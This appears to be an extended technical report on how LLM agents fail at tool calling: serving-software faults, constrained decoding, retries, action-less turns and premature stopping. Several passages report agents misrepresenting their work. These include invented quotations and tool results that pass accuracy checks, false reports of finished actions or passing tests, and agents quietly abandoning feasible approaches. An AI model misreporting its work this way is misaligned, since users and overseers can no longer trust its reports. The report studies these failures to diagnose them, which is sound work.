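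Maverick's more serious failures began in longer tasks. In one run, it wrote a valid call and then went on to invent the tool's reply, an error message that broke down into endlessly repeated fragments. A harness can prevent invented replies like this one by stopping generation at the marker that closes the call. Similar repetition occurred in 14 of Maverick's 28 failed runs on a task with four spreadsheets, often while it was correcting code.

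DeepSeek V3.1 also made errors but usually corrected them. It scored 92.2% on the full benchmark, compared with 59.4% for DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture. Roig plausibly attributes the difference to V3.1's additional training for agentic work, but the details of that training are not public. Roig does not give a total for malformed calls across the 900 runs, so the study is better evidence of how these errors unfold than of how common they are. The three models it tested date from 2025.

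### Faults in the serving software

The harness sends a list of messages, but the model takes a single string of tokens as input. A chat template, a small program that comes with the model, builds this string and inserts markers that show who wrote each message. After the model replies, a parser in the serving software searches the text for tool calls and passes them to the harness as structured data. A fault in the template corrupts the model's input, and a faulty parser can discard a correct output.

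vLLM describes both kinds of fault in Kimi K2, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Its developer, Moonshot AI, also offers the model through its own service. On a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service returned 1,286 responses with tool calls, all of them valid. The same model on vLLM version 0.11.0 returned only 248, of which 218 were valid.

The largest problem was a missing marker for the start of the assistant's turn. Kimi's template has an option that adds this marker to the end of the prompt. As a security measure, vLLM passed on only options that the template's code declared by name, and this one was undeclared. The prompt therefore ended after the user's message, and the model continued the text as prose instead of replying. The engineer found the fault by building the prompt by hand and sending it straight to the model, which made most of the failures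 disappear.

Another fault affected earlier messages that contained a tool call but no prose. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and Kimi's template, which could handle only text, copied the list into the prompt in programming notation.

The third fault was in the parser. Every Kimi tool call should have an identifier such as "functions.search:2". The model sometimes wrote "search:2" instead, apparently because the conversation history contained identifiers in that style from other systems. The parser discarded these otherwise correct calls because their identifiers had no full stop. Moonshot's own service avoids the problem by renaming the identifiers in the history before the model reads them.

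After Moonshot corrected the template, vLLM returned 1,325 responses with tool calls, and 1,007 of them (76.00%) were valid. The remaining errors included calls to tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot's service blocks these calls with a component named the "Enforcer", which vLLM did not have.

Moonshot AI runs the same test on companies that sell access to its models, and its *K2 Vendor Verifier* publishes each provider's schema accuracy, the share of tool calls whose arguments satisfy the schema. The table shows results from 15 November 2025 for Moonshot and nine alternatives it tested with both models. vLLM and SGLang are open-source programs, and the rest are commercial services.

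| Provider or software | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Fireworks | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.77% | 98.96% |
| NovitaAI | 100.00% | 96.46% |
| DeepInfra | 100.00% | 86.91% |
| Chutes | 96.70% | 83.05% |
| vLLM | 76.00% | 87.22% |
| SGLang | 73.13% | 95.52% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.44% | 95.74% |
| Together | 71.96% | 84.63% |

The share of a model's calls that were invalid ranged from zero to more than a quarter, depending on the provider. A provider's result with one model also poorly predicted its result with another. DeepInfra had no errors with K2 0905 but failed on 13% of calls with K2 Thinking, while SGLang did 22 percentage points better with K2 Thinking than with K2 0905.

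A provider can return well-formed calls at the wrong times, so Moonshot also compares each provider's decisions to call a tool with those of its own service. It calculates the precision *P* (the share of the provider's calls that Moonshot's service also made) and the recall *R* (the share of Moonshot's calls that the provider also made), and combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Groq's calls with K2 0905 were all valid, but Groq scored only 69.52% on this measure. Moonshot accepts 80% or more, because repeated runs of its own service averaged only 84%.

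Moonshot sells access to these models and uses its own service as the standard, so it has an interest in the comparison. That interest matters less for schema accuracy, which is checked mechanically, than for the decision to call a tool, where Moonshot's choice counts as correct by definition. Moonshot's service also has faults. In a forum post, *Tool Calling Specification Violation on Moonshot API*, a developer of the Kilo harness reported that the service rejected tool definitions containing standard data types such as true/false values, which makes a request fail before the model writes anything.

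A newer test that Moonshot released with Kimi K2.6 covers more of the serving process. According to Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many complaints about K2 Thinking's benchmark scores came from wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks tokens. The new test checks these settings first, keeps the tool-call test, and adds image tasks, long mathematical answers and a full coding benchmark. The long answers can reveal memory errors and damage from compressing the model that short tests miss.

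Models also differ in the parser they need. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) had to select a vLLM parser for each model, and could not find out which call format the developers of one family, Velvet, had used in training. Where a model supported both native calls and calls written as plain text, the study tested both and reported the better result. This is fair to the model, but an agent developer who picks the other format may get a lower success rate.

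### Format sensitivity on the Berkeley leaderboard

The *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* tests whether models call the right functions with the right arguments. Version 4 added a part on format sensitivity, which is how much a model's performance depends on the format of its instructions and calls. A developer may not see this sensitivity in an ordinary score. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, which describes one way to run the benchmark, lists 22 sets of tasks, none specifically about format.

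Two experiments in 2026 used BFCL tasks to measure the effects of output format. In *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, Chen, Chen and Kong (2026) examined calls with the right function and arguments but the wrong field names. For instance, a model asked to find a greatest common divisor might correctly choose *math.gcd* but label the fields "function_name" and "parameters" instead of "name" and "arguments". The usual scoring marks this as wrong. Chen and colleagues rescored the same outputs with a program that accepted the alternative names.

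The second scoring reversed some conclusions. A prompt that specified the expected fields raised Qwen3-4B's usual score by 20.3 points, from 42.0%, but lowered its score by 9.0 points when the scoring accepted alternative names. The prompt had helped the model use the right labels but made its choice of functions or arguments slightly worse. These were single runs on 300 tasks, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain. The usual score is still relevant to agents because a real harness would also reject the wrong labels unless its developer had allowed for them.

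*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared calls written in JSON with calls written as program code, using 14 models and 309 BFCL tasks. Average accuracy was almost the same, 78.6% for JSON and 77.0% for code, but the results varied by type of task. Code was about 10 points better on one set of tasks that required choosing among several functions. It was 14 points worse on tasks that required several calls at once, largely because three OpenAI models encoded line breaks incorrectly. Granite made a similar mistake in the KAMI runs, and both errors came from embedding one language inside another.

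### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is writing. Moonshot's Enforcer uses it, as do the structured-output features of several model providers. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, describe the method, which needs a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted output. For tool calls, the software can derive the grammar from the tool schemas. It then repeats four steps:

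1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. The software works out which tokens the grammar permits after the text so far.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 100%.
4. It picks a token from those that remain and adds it to the text.

The new probability of a permitted token *x* is *p*(*x*)/*Z*, where *p*(*x*) is the model's probability for *x* and *Z* is the total probability of all permitted tokens. Any other token gets 0. Suppose the model has written a complete argument and gives 60% to ending its response, 30% to a closing brace and 10% to a comma. The grammar does not permit the response to end while a brace is open, so Granite's missing brace could not occur under this system. The probability of the closing brace rises to 75% and that of the comma to 25%.

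The grammar can also restrict the tool name to the available tools and require certain arguments, but it cannot ensure that the call suits the task. In several KAMI runs, agents asked to count orders above a given value filtered the database by order number instead of order amount. Both are valid column names, so a grammar would accept either.

Lee and colleagues found an extreme case with gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 59.4 points when they enforced an XML grammar, compared with 2.7 points when they only asked for XML. Under the grammar, the model produced valid XML but filled the answer field with phrases about how to solve the problem instead of an answer. The older gpt-5-nano did well with the same prompt and grammar, so the problem was specific to the newer model.

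Truncation remains possible too, because a response can reach its length limit before the grammar permits an ending.

Masking can also push the model toward unlikely outputs, because it filters only the next token. Suppose a model begins with token A 90% of the time and with token B 10% of the time. After A, it finishes in a valid format 1% of the time, and after B, 90% of the time. Without masking, only about 9% of the model's valid outputs begin with A (0.009 out of 0.099). If the mask permits both tokens at the start, the masked model still begins with A 90% of the time, and the mask then forces the rest into a format the model would rarely have produced. Researchers have developed methods that correct for this using approximate probabilities, because the exact ones are impractical to calculate.

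### Whether format constraints weaken reasoning

Guaranteeing the output format would not be worthwhile if it made the model reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu et al., 2024) reported a significant decline in reasoning when models had to answer in formats such as JSON or XML. Its figures are now mainly of historical interest because it tested models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, but it started a dispute that continued into 2026.

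In an early objection, Kurt's *Say What You Mean* disputed the paper's evaluations and its conclusion that structured generation lowers performance. The objection came from .txt, a company that develops constrained decoding software and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but later independent research also found reasons to doubt the conclusion. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) cites an analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

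Lee and colleagues tested separately whether requesting a format distracts the model from the problem and whether masking distorts its choice of tokens. They gave six open-weight models questions in mathematics, science and logic under three conditions: free-form answers, a requested format, and a format both requested and enforced.

Average accuracy was 61.5% for free-form answers, 57.3% when the prompt only requested a format, and 55.7% when masking was added. The request therefore accounted for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. Masking raised the share of answers in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. For these models, switching off constrained decoding would recover little of the lost accuracy and make many more outputs invalid.

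When Lee and colleagues only requested a format, the average accuracy of three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and gpt-5.4-nano, rose by 1.2 to 2.5 points. On logic puzzles, a template with a field for reasoning seems to have helped some models work through the constraints in order.

In Fan's tests, by contrast, Haiku 4.5's accuracy on 100 hard competition problems fell from 88.7% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 52.5% when it had to answer in a detailed JSON format. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. To rule out the length of the instructions as the cause, Fan also asked for the same information in prose, and Haiku scored 80.7%.

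The two findings on Haiku are compatible. Fan's format made answers longer by requiring fields for the known values, the approach, and a check of each step. Fan attributes Haiku's decline largely to responses that ran out of tokens, so a shorter format or a higher limit might remove most of the decline. Running out of tokens does not explain every case, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the token budget and no truncated responses.

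Fan's explanation is that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, so formatting lowers accuracy only on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. In support, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on difficult competition mathematics when the format was added, which is seven fewer correct answers out of 133. But Sonnet and Haiku had almost the same accuracy on the hard problems without the format, and only Haiku's fell with it. Without a way to measure spare capacity in advance, the theory can't be used to predict which model's accuracy will fall.

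Both Fan and Lee et al. recommend letting the model reason before it has to format anything. In Fan's experiment, Haiku's accuracy recovered from 54.3% to 82.0% when it solved the problem in prose and then converted the solution to JSON. Lee et al. used a separate request for the conversion, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. Nguyen, Silva et al. (2026) separate the two steps within one response by switching on the formatting constraint only after the model has produced a trigger token.

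Most of these experiments tested answers to questions, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling, where a correct answer must also have the right format. Fan tested one setting closer to an agent's. When the programming interface forced GPT-4o-mini to respond with a function call, its accuracy on the hard problems fell from 60% to 10%, and it wrote only the arguments, with no reasoning before them. When the call was optional, accuracy was 57%, but the model used the function in only 8 of 100 responses. Requiring an agent to act at every step can therefore prevent it from reasoning, but making the action optional can mean that it never acts. A ReAct agent avoids the first problem because it writes a thought before each action.

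GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and none of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The evidence supports letting a model reason before a constrained call, but it gives little reason to avoid constrained calls altogether.

### Retrying after a parse error

When a call fails, most harnesses can add an error message to the prompt and query the model again. LangChain recommends such retries alongside clearer format instructions, native tool calls and more capable models. Every retry takes time and tokens, and in KAMI it also used up one of the agent's 20 responses. According to a case study of .txt published by JSON Schema, the project behind the standard for describing JSON data, a retry may never succeed. Although the study promotes constrained decoding as the alternative, Granite's 19 failed retries support that claim.

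Retries are still worth having because even a low error rate per call can end many long runs. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and has a 1% chance of writing an unparseable call at each. If the harness ended the run at the first error, it would lose about 39.5% of runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

If the harness allows two retries, the run ends only after three errors in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of this at a given step is 0.01³, or one in a million. Over 50 steps, the risk is about 0.005%.

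Consecutive errors are rarely independent, though. If an attempt that follows an error fails half the time, the chance of three errors in a row is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25% per step. The risk over 50 steps is then 1 − 0.9975⁵⁰, or about 12%, more than 2,000 times as high as with independent errors. The error rate on the first attempt is 1% in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to predict how reliable the agent will be.

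Some errors have a more than 50% chance of recurring on a retry. At 50%, 19 failed retries in a row would happen about once in 524,000 errors, but Roig saw it in a sample of 30 runs. Some causes persist between attempts. For example, Kimi K2 copied a wrong identifier from the conversation history, and an ordinary retry would have left that history in place. The failed call also stays in the prompt, where the model may copy it again.

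More retries do not help with errors that the agent repeats on every attempt. If 1% of steps produce an error and 10% of those errors repeat on every retry, 0.1% of steps produce an error that the agent cannot correct. Such errors would end about 4.9% of 50-step runs, even with unlimited retries.

Better error messages can lower that share. Roig recommends messages that suggest a correction as well as report the failure. When Granite left out a brace, the error message mentioned escaping, and Granite used some of its attempts to change the escaping. A message that gave the position of the missing brace would have been more useful, although Granite also failed to recover in some runs where the message stated the problem exactly. For those errors, the harness has to do more than change the message. It can remove the failed call from the prompt before retrying, or retry with constrained decoding.

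## Reasoning that ends without an action

An action-less turn is a model response that contains reasoning or prose but no executable action. Granite attempted a call but left out a closing brace, whereas an action-less turn contains no call for the parser to find, even though the model has often named the right next step. Nothing outside the conversation changes, and the harness determines whether the agent gets another turn.

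### Unproductive thinking in LiveMCP-101

Yin, Shen and colleagues (2025) named one version of this failure in *LiveMCP-101*. Their benchmark has 101 tasks that require several tools. Agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. The reference solutions average 5.4 tool calls. Agents worked in the ReAct format, with 76 to 125 tools available and at most 30 rounds per task.

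Yin and colleagues call a failure "unproductive thinking" when the agent recognises that it needs a tool, and may even plan the arguments, but never makes a relevant call. In their example, a user asked for a JSON file showing how far the yen and the euro were over- or undervalued against the dollar, judging by Big Mac prices. The agent worked out the formulas, named the tool that returns exchange rates and chose the fields for the file. But it made no tool calls, so it fetched no rates and wrote no file.

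Two other categories in the benchmark can also involve a missing call. In "ignoring requirement", the agent overlooks part of the task and so never selects a tool for it. In "overconfident self-solving", the agent answers from its own knowledge. For example, one agent gave the wrong roots for an equation without using the available mathematics tool. A reminder to act could help the agent with the Big Mac plan, but an agent that has already given an answer might repeat it.

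The most common error was a well-formed call with the wrong content, such as a search for the wrong shop. This affected 16% to 25% of tasks even for the top models and was a more common cause of failure than unproductive thinking. The 18 models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best, GPT-5, solved 58.42% of the tasks. Raising the limit from 15 to 25 rounds helped, but a limit of 50 brought no further gain.

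### Calls lost in the reasoning text

A reasoning model writes its reasoning first, set off by markers, and then the content of its reply, and the serving software has to separate the two. According to NVIDIA's documentation, its serving framework Dynamo removes the reasoning first and searches only the remaining text for tool calls. vLLM also takes tool calls only from the content. A valid call inside the reasoning therefore never reaches the harness.

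This order makes sense because a model may consider a call in its reasoning and then reject it. Red Hat warns of the opposite error, in which a parser misplaces the boundary between the reasoning and the call and takes arguments from the reasoning instead.

Qwen3.5 models sometimes start a tool call without first closing their reasoning. vLLM's parser for these models treats the start of a call as the end of the reasoning. This recovers the call, but it could also lead the agent to run a call that the model was only drafting. LocalAI's *Interleaved Thinking with Tool Calls* lists a related bug in llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, that can leave calls by Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 in the reasoning field. The developer would then see reasoning but no action, even though the model wrote the call.

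A model can also plan a tool call in its reasoning and never write it. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) tested agents that look up values in the datasheets of electronic components and must finish by calling a submit tool. They ran 25 tasks three times with each model. They observed Qwen3.6-27B planning the submit call in its reasoning, then ending its turn without making it.

| Model | Runs lost to engine errors | Runs with the correct value |
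|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 75 | 75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 75 | 75 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 17 of 75 (23%) | 57 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 1 of 75 (1.3%) | 73 |

Engine errors include timeouts, so 23% is an upper limit for missing submit calls. Ye and Lin attribute the errors to a known problem in how vLLM handles Qwen's reasoning mode, not to a lack of ability, and the results with reasoning off support this explanation. Switching reasoning off also cut the average time per run from 130 to 64 seconds. It is an easy fix for looking up a value in a document, but harder tasks may need the reasoning.

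An earlier version of the same harness prevented tool calls in a different way, by requiring answers to follow a JSON schema. With Claude, the schema applied only to the final answer. The software serving Qwen masked any token that did not fit the schema, starting with the first, so the model could never write the token that opens a tool call. Qwen answered every question without opening the datasheet and invented quotations as evidence. Its answers still passed the accuracy check, and Ye and Lin discovered the fault only from the log of tool calls.

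*ToolFailBench* (2026) found similar answers from two older models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b. On tasks that required tools, no call from either model was executed, yet some of their answers cited a tool by name and gave plausible values. The parser may be partly responsible for the lack of executed calls from mistral-7b.

### Announcing an action and ending the turn

"I will now run the tests" is a useful progress note if a tool call follows it, but if the model ends its turn there, the tests don't run.

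Chat training is a plausible cause. In an ordinary conversation, the assistant replies and then waits for the user, so a model trained on many conversations may learn to stop after addressing the user. An agent in the middle of a task has to keep going. The evidence is indirect and comes mainly from what developers do to counteract the habit. For example, *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a voice model whose training labels each turn that contains a tool call by whether an announcement is required, optional or disallowed, and penalises premature promises.

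OpenAI's recent models label their messages with a "phase" that separates commentary from the final answer. If a harness drops these labels when it rebuilds the conversation, models such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 can stop early on long tasks, according to *What's New*, the update page of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Presumably the old progress notes then look like final answers, and the model follows their example.

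In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models promise a later action without making the tool call needed for it. They gave models 293 requests, such as one for a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow, in a harness that ended the turn at the first message without a tool call. In one setup, which included a scheduling tool, four small open-weight models left out the call for 16.4% of the promises that needed one.

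More than half of these promises were in replies that mainly asked the user for a missing detail, such as the time of the reminder. With those replies excluded, the rate was 7.6%. By model, it was 0% for Gemma 4 12B, about 5% for Qwen3.5 9B, 9% for Ministral 3 14B and 10% for Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate run, OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol had a rate of 1.2%, though it judged its own replies. All these rates come from single requests, and an agent on a long coding task has many more opportunities to leave out a call.

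### Planning until the tokens run out

Reasoning counts toward the length limit of a response, so a model that keeps revising its plan can reach the limit before it writes a tool call. In the forum post *thinking_token_budget silently ignored*, a user reported that Qwen3.5-9B sometimes spent all its output tokens on reasoning about dense document pages and never produced the requested JSON. The user tried to cap the reasoning, but the software did not apply the setting.

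Planning can also go on for many turns. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li et al., 2025) analysed about 4,000 trajectories from 19 models attempting real software issues in the OpenHands harness. It describes "analysis paralysis", in which an agent writes increasingly elaborate plans but carries out little of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each trajectory from 0 to 10 for how much the agent favoured its own reasoning over feedback from the environment. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Among reasoning models, each additional point was associated with a success rate about 7.9 percentage points lower.

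The score also counts agents that send several actions at once or give up early, so it doesn't measure how often turns end without an action. The correlation doesn't prove that overthinking causes failure, since a weaker model may both plan more and solve less. The amount of reasoning doesn't explain the scores, since OpenAI's o1 scored slightly worse with low reasoning effort (2.77) than with high effort (2.43).

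Switching o1 from text actions to native tool calls lowered its overthinking score from 2.43 to 1.05 and raised the share of issues it solved from 29.1% to 47.7%. On the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, native calls raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%, so Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the call format explains the whole gain. o1 dates from 2024, and current models have had much more training on tool use.

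The effect of asking for reasoning before each action depends heavily on the model. The table shows results from *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) under otherwise matching tool instructions.

| Model | Tool calls, no reasoning first | Tool calls, reasoning first | Accuracy, no reasoning first | Accuracy, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 1,288 | 1 | 42.4% | 23.2% |
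| Llama 70B | 1,243 | 0 | 77.8% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,438 | 841 | 28.8% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,797 | 1,306 | 89.4% | 88.6% |

The Llama models almost stopped calling tools, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points. Qwen3-1.7B also made fewer calls, but its accuracy rose by 23 points, so many of the calls it dropped were probably unnecessary. The call counts do not show whether the Llama models answered from memory or described their calls in prose instead of making them.

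### One message in two harnesses

Suppose the hypothetical coding agent has changed the two files outside "vendor" and then sends the message "I will now run the tests" without a tool call. The table shows how two harnesses handle this message.

| | Implicit termination rule | Required submit action |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Finds no call | Finds no call |
| Harness's interpretation | The agent has finished | The agent has not finished |
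| Next event | The harness returns the sentence as the final answer | The harness asks the agent to continue or submit |
| State of the project | The tests never run, and old configuration files no longer work | The agent can run the tests, see the failure and fix it |
| Log | A normal ending and a failed task | One extra turn and possibly a passed task |

UK AISI provides the first kind of loop in Inspect as *generate_loop()*. If a user is present, the harm is small because they can type "go ahead". In an unattended run, nobody replies and the task stays unfinished.

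An agent that ends its turn without a required submit action may not get another attempt. Ye and Lin's harness raises an error when a turn ends without the submit call, and the run counts as an engine error.

The same sentence can therefore appear in the results as a premature termination, a wrong answer or an engine error. In LiveMCP-101 it could count as unproductive thinking if the agent had made no relevant call, and in a harness that sends reminders it may not appear among the failures. A difference in reported rates between two studies may come from their harnesses rather than their models.

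### When a message is the right response

An agent is sometimes right to end a turn without an action. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes three situations in which an agent should not simply take the next step. The agent may lack the information for a valid call, as when a user writes "give Sarah a bonus" without specifying which Sarah or how much. It may be unable to confirm the current state or whether its last action worked. Or the next step may have serious consequences that the user has not approved. A further check can sometimes settle the state, but approval and most missing details have to come from the user.

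*RealControlBench* (2026) tests the choice between calling a tool, asking for missing arguments, and abstaining because no suitable tool exists. Its multi-turn part has 2,700 pairs of cases for each of these responses. A harness that accepts only tool calls can't accept a question or an abstention unless it offers them as tools.

### Continue messages and prompt rules

The mildest fix is to automatically send the agent a message asking it to continue. Developers using UK AISI's Inspect can write this message themselves. The reminder uses one turn, and the model can still reason in prose before it acts. As with retries after a parse error, some faults recur on every attempt, so the harness also needs to limit the number of reminders.

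A continue message is a poor reply to a question. If the agent has asked when to send a reminder, "please continue" doesn't give it a time, and it may invent one. With some models, a continue message would often follow a question. In the scheduler setup of Tang and colleagues, 36.5% of GPT-6.1 Sol's replies fell outside the main categories, and in most of these it asked a question before acting. OpenAI advises developers to specify in the prompt which decisions need the user's input, which would at least tell the agent when to ask.

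Tang and colleagues tested three other repairs on the small models. The first added facts to the prompt about when the agent runs and what it can do between messages. The second added explicit rules, including one against promising a later action without scheduling it. In the third, a checker examined each finished reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. The table shows the changes in percentage points for cases where a scheduler was available.

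| Repair | Failed replies | Promises without the call | Refusals of feasible requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt | −0.1 | +6.4 | +1.9 |
| Rules in the prompt | −4.4 | +0.7 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −12.5 | −5.6 | +0.8 |

Failed replies also include false reports of finished actions and promises that no tool could fulfil. The 6.4-point increase may be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero. The rules reduced failures partly by making the models decline reminder requests they could have handled.

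Rewriting worked best, although the same checker triggered the rewrites and scored the results. Rewriting also doesn't change the tool calls, so the user learns that there is no reminder but still doesn't have one. A continue message gives the model another chance to set it.

### Forced tool choice

Forced tool choice prevents a model from replying with prose alone. According to the forum answer *How does tool_choice effect vllm?*, "auto" lets the model decide whether to call a tool, "none" forbids calls, and "required" makes every response contain one. With "required", an implicit termination rule would never end the run, so the agent needs a submit tool to finish.

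Salikhov (2026), in *Open models as a gpt-5.4-mini replacement*, ran a shop-management agent on 100 simulated tasks in which text answers did not count. Forced tool choice suits such a benchmark, but some providers rejected it when the model's reasoning was on. For Kimi K2.7 and GLM 5.1, Salikhov turned off forced tool choice and added a prompt reminder that only a tool call is a valid answer. Kimi averaged 0.868 with this setup, compared with 0.907 for the OpenAI models the agent was built for. A strong model can evidently do well without forced tool choice, although Salikhov did not compare Kimi with and without it.

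Forcing tool calls can also make a model keep searching instead of stopping early. Ye and Lin forced tool calls in a test where every document tool returned empty content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 finished all 25 runs and correctly declined to give a value in 24 of them. Qwen3.6-27B failed to finish 17 runs, mostly because it kept calling tools until it ran out of tokens.

Claude and GPT-5.1 could decline because the submit tool accepted a refusal. Without such an option, an agent that needs to ask a question has to guess the missing arguments or make a call it doesn't need. Forcing a call can also stop the model from reasoning first, as it did for GPT-4o-mini in Fan's experiment.

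### Tools for thinking, asking and submitting

A tool that does nothing can make room for reasoning under forced tool choice. UK AISI's *Standard Tools* includes "think", which lets a model add a reasoning step as a call. But the tool can hide a planning loop. Ten "think" calls in a row are ten valid actions, so the parser reports no problem even though the task makes no progress. A harness can catch this by limiting consecutive "think" calls. The tool does not help an agent that needs information from the user, because the user never receives the thought.

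A required submit action prevents an announcement from ending the run, but an agent with a question may submit the question as if it were the result. To address this, the benchmark in Salikhov's study has the agent submit an outcome with its answer, and one of the outcomes is "needs clarification". Still, when several products matched a customer's description, Kimi picked one instead of asking. GLM 5.1 and MiniMax M3 more often had trouble submitting, completing the work but then reporting the request as unsupported or running out of steps.

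Inspect also has a tool, *ask_user()*, that lets the agent ask for free text, a yes or no, or a choice from a list, as described in UK AISI's *Agent Intervention*. Because the question is a tool call, the harness can accept it and still treat "I will now run the tests" without a tool call as an error. The tool depends on someone being there to answer, so for unattended runs the developer has to decide in advance whether an agent with a question should wait, make an assumption and report it, or stop.

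## Stopping before the task is complete

An agent terminates prematurely when it ends the run before meeting the task's requirements, although it could have continued. This can happen by accident when the agent announces an action without making a tool call. In other runs, the agent's last response is well formed, with a correct *submit* call or a proper closing message, but part of the work is still undone.

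### A formal definition and its opposite

*Diagnosing with Insights* states premature termination as a condition that software can check at the end of a trajectory:

`¬ goalMet(output_last, endReq(H))`

Here *H* is the conversation history, and *endReq(H)* is the list of end conditions. The software takes the conditions from the first step that states any, and adds required labels such as "Exact Answer". A language model then judges whether the last step's output meets them (*goalMet*). ¬ means "not", so the agent has stopped too early if the model's answer is no.

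The opposite fault, termination miss, has its own condition:

`∃ n_f : |N_post| > 0 ∧ continued(n_f, N_post)`

The final output comes at some step *n_f*, at least one agent step follows it, and those later steps (*N_post*) contain further reasoning or tool calls.

Suppose the invented coding agent stops after its first failed test. If it reports the failure, the judge can see that the output does not meet the end conditions. If it falsely reports that all tests pass, a judge that reads only the output may conclude that the conditions are met.

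The condition also covers runs that the agent did not choose to end. In one trajectory described in the paper, a content filter blocked a request and the run halted with the task unfinished. To count only agents' own decisions to stop, a researcher also has to check why the harness ended each run.

Automatic labels are not very reliable either. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the paper's system identified the right type of failure in 45.87% of 303 trajectories, compared with 18.15% when the model simply read the whole trajectory. The researchers had inserted the failures, which were of ten types, into successful runs.

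An agent can also work too long without giving a final answer. *Termination Lag* (2026) saved the code after every step of coding runs and tested each version later, without showing the agents the results. Agents, including those running on Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, kept working after they had produced a correct patch. A later edit can overwrite that patch.

The agent does not see the hidden tests, so it cannot be sure that its patch is correct. Rerunning its own tests is necessary unless the patch already works, so an agent that learns to skip this check will save time on some tasks and stop too early on others.

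### Treating one stage as the whole task

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) gave agents 100 research tasks based on published papers. Each agent received a summary of earlier work and an open question, but not the paper's method or result. It then had to complete six stages without human help: planning, literature search, experiments, analysis, writing, and a review of its own report. Eight combinations of model and harness each attempted every task once, producing 800 runs that averaged 92.3 steps.

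Qwen3.7-max, running in the Claude Code harness, ended one of these runs after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had finished only the planning stage, with a hypothesis, a rejected alternative and a description of what would disprove the hypothesis. It wrote in its last message that it was stopping, and ended with "Ready for your next instruction." It had written no code and recorded no results, and the run scored zero.

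Fei and colleagues define premature termination as giving up "at the first sign of execution friction", but this agent had met no friction because it had not tried to execute anything. Its last message suggests it treated the end of a stage as the end of its turn and handed control to a user who was not there. The harness recorded the end of a turn as the stop reason, so it accepted the message as final.

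Such extreme cases seem to be a small part of the benchmark's failures. An AI judge assigned 12,712 failure labels of 45 types across the 800 runs. Roughly 390 of these labels were for early stopping, excessive tuning of minor settings, or persistence with a failed approach. Even if all 390 were early stops, they would affect fewer than half of the runs.

The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). Fei and colleagues are less confident in the group of labels that includes early stopping, because those labels depend more on interpretation than, for example, the label for a mismatch between a report and its code.

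### Declaring a feasible task infeasible

An agent needs a way to report that a task cannot be done, but offering one can cause it to stop too early. In WebArena, a 2023 benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, GPT-4 labeled many feasible tasks impossible when the prompt allowed that answer. Current models are far more capable, but developers still have to balance the risk of agents giving up on feasible tasks against the risk of them continuing with impossible ones.

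*BAGEN* (2026) measured this balance by having models forecast during a run whether the task was still feasible. Stopping each run at the first forecast of "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens but also had the highest rate of such false alarms, 6.6%.

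The forecasts were therefore useful, though whether the savings justify the lost successes depends on the task. Models in *BAGEN* also tended to identify infeasible tasks late and remain too optimistic, so giving up too easily may not have been their main problem.

An agent can also give up on a feasible step and still finish the run. In a task from Fei and colleagues, GLM-5.2 tried a strong pretrained model for restoring images, which took 73 seconds on one image and then hung. The agent concluded that such models were broken or too slow to be practical on its graphics hardware, and delivered a weaker model it had trained itself.

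The agent had caused the problem, not the hardware, by stopping earlier jobs in a way that left processes occupying the graphics processor. Elsewhere in the log, it identified this cause and noted that the strong model might now work, but it did not return to that model. The run ended normally with a result below the published standard, so its stop reason did not show that the agent had abandoned a feasible approach.

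### Taking partial evidence for a complete search

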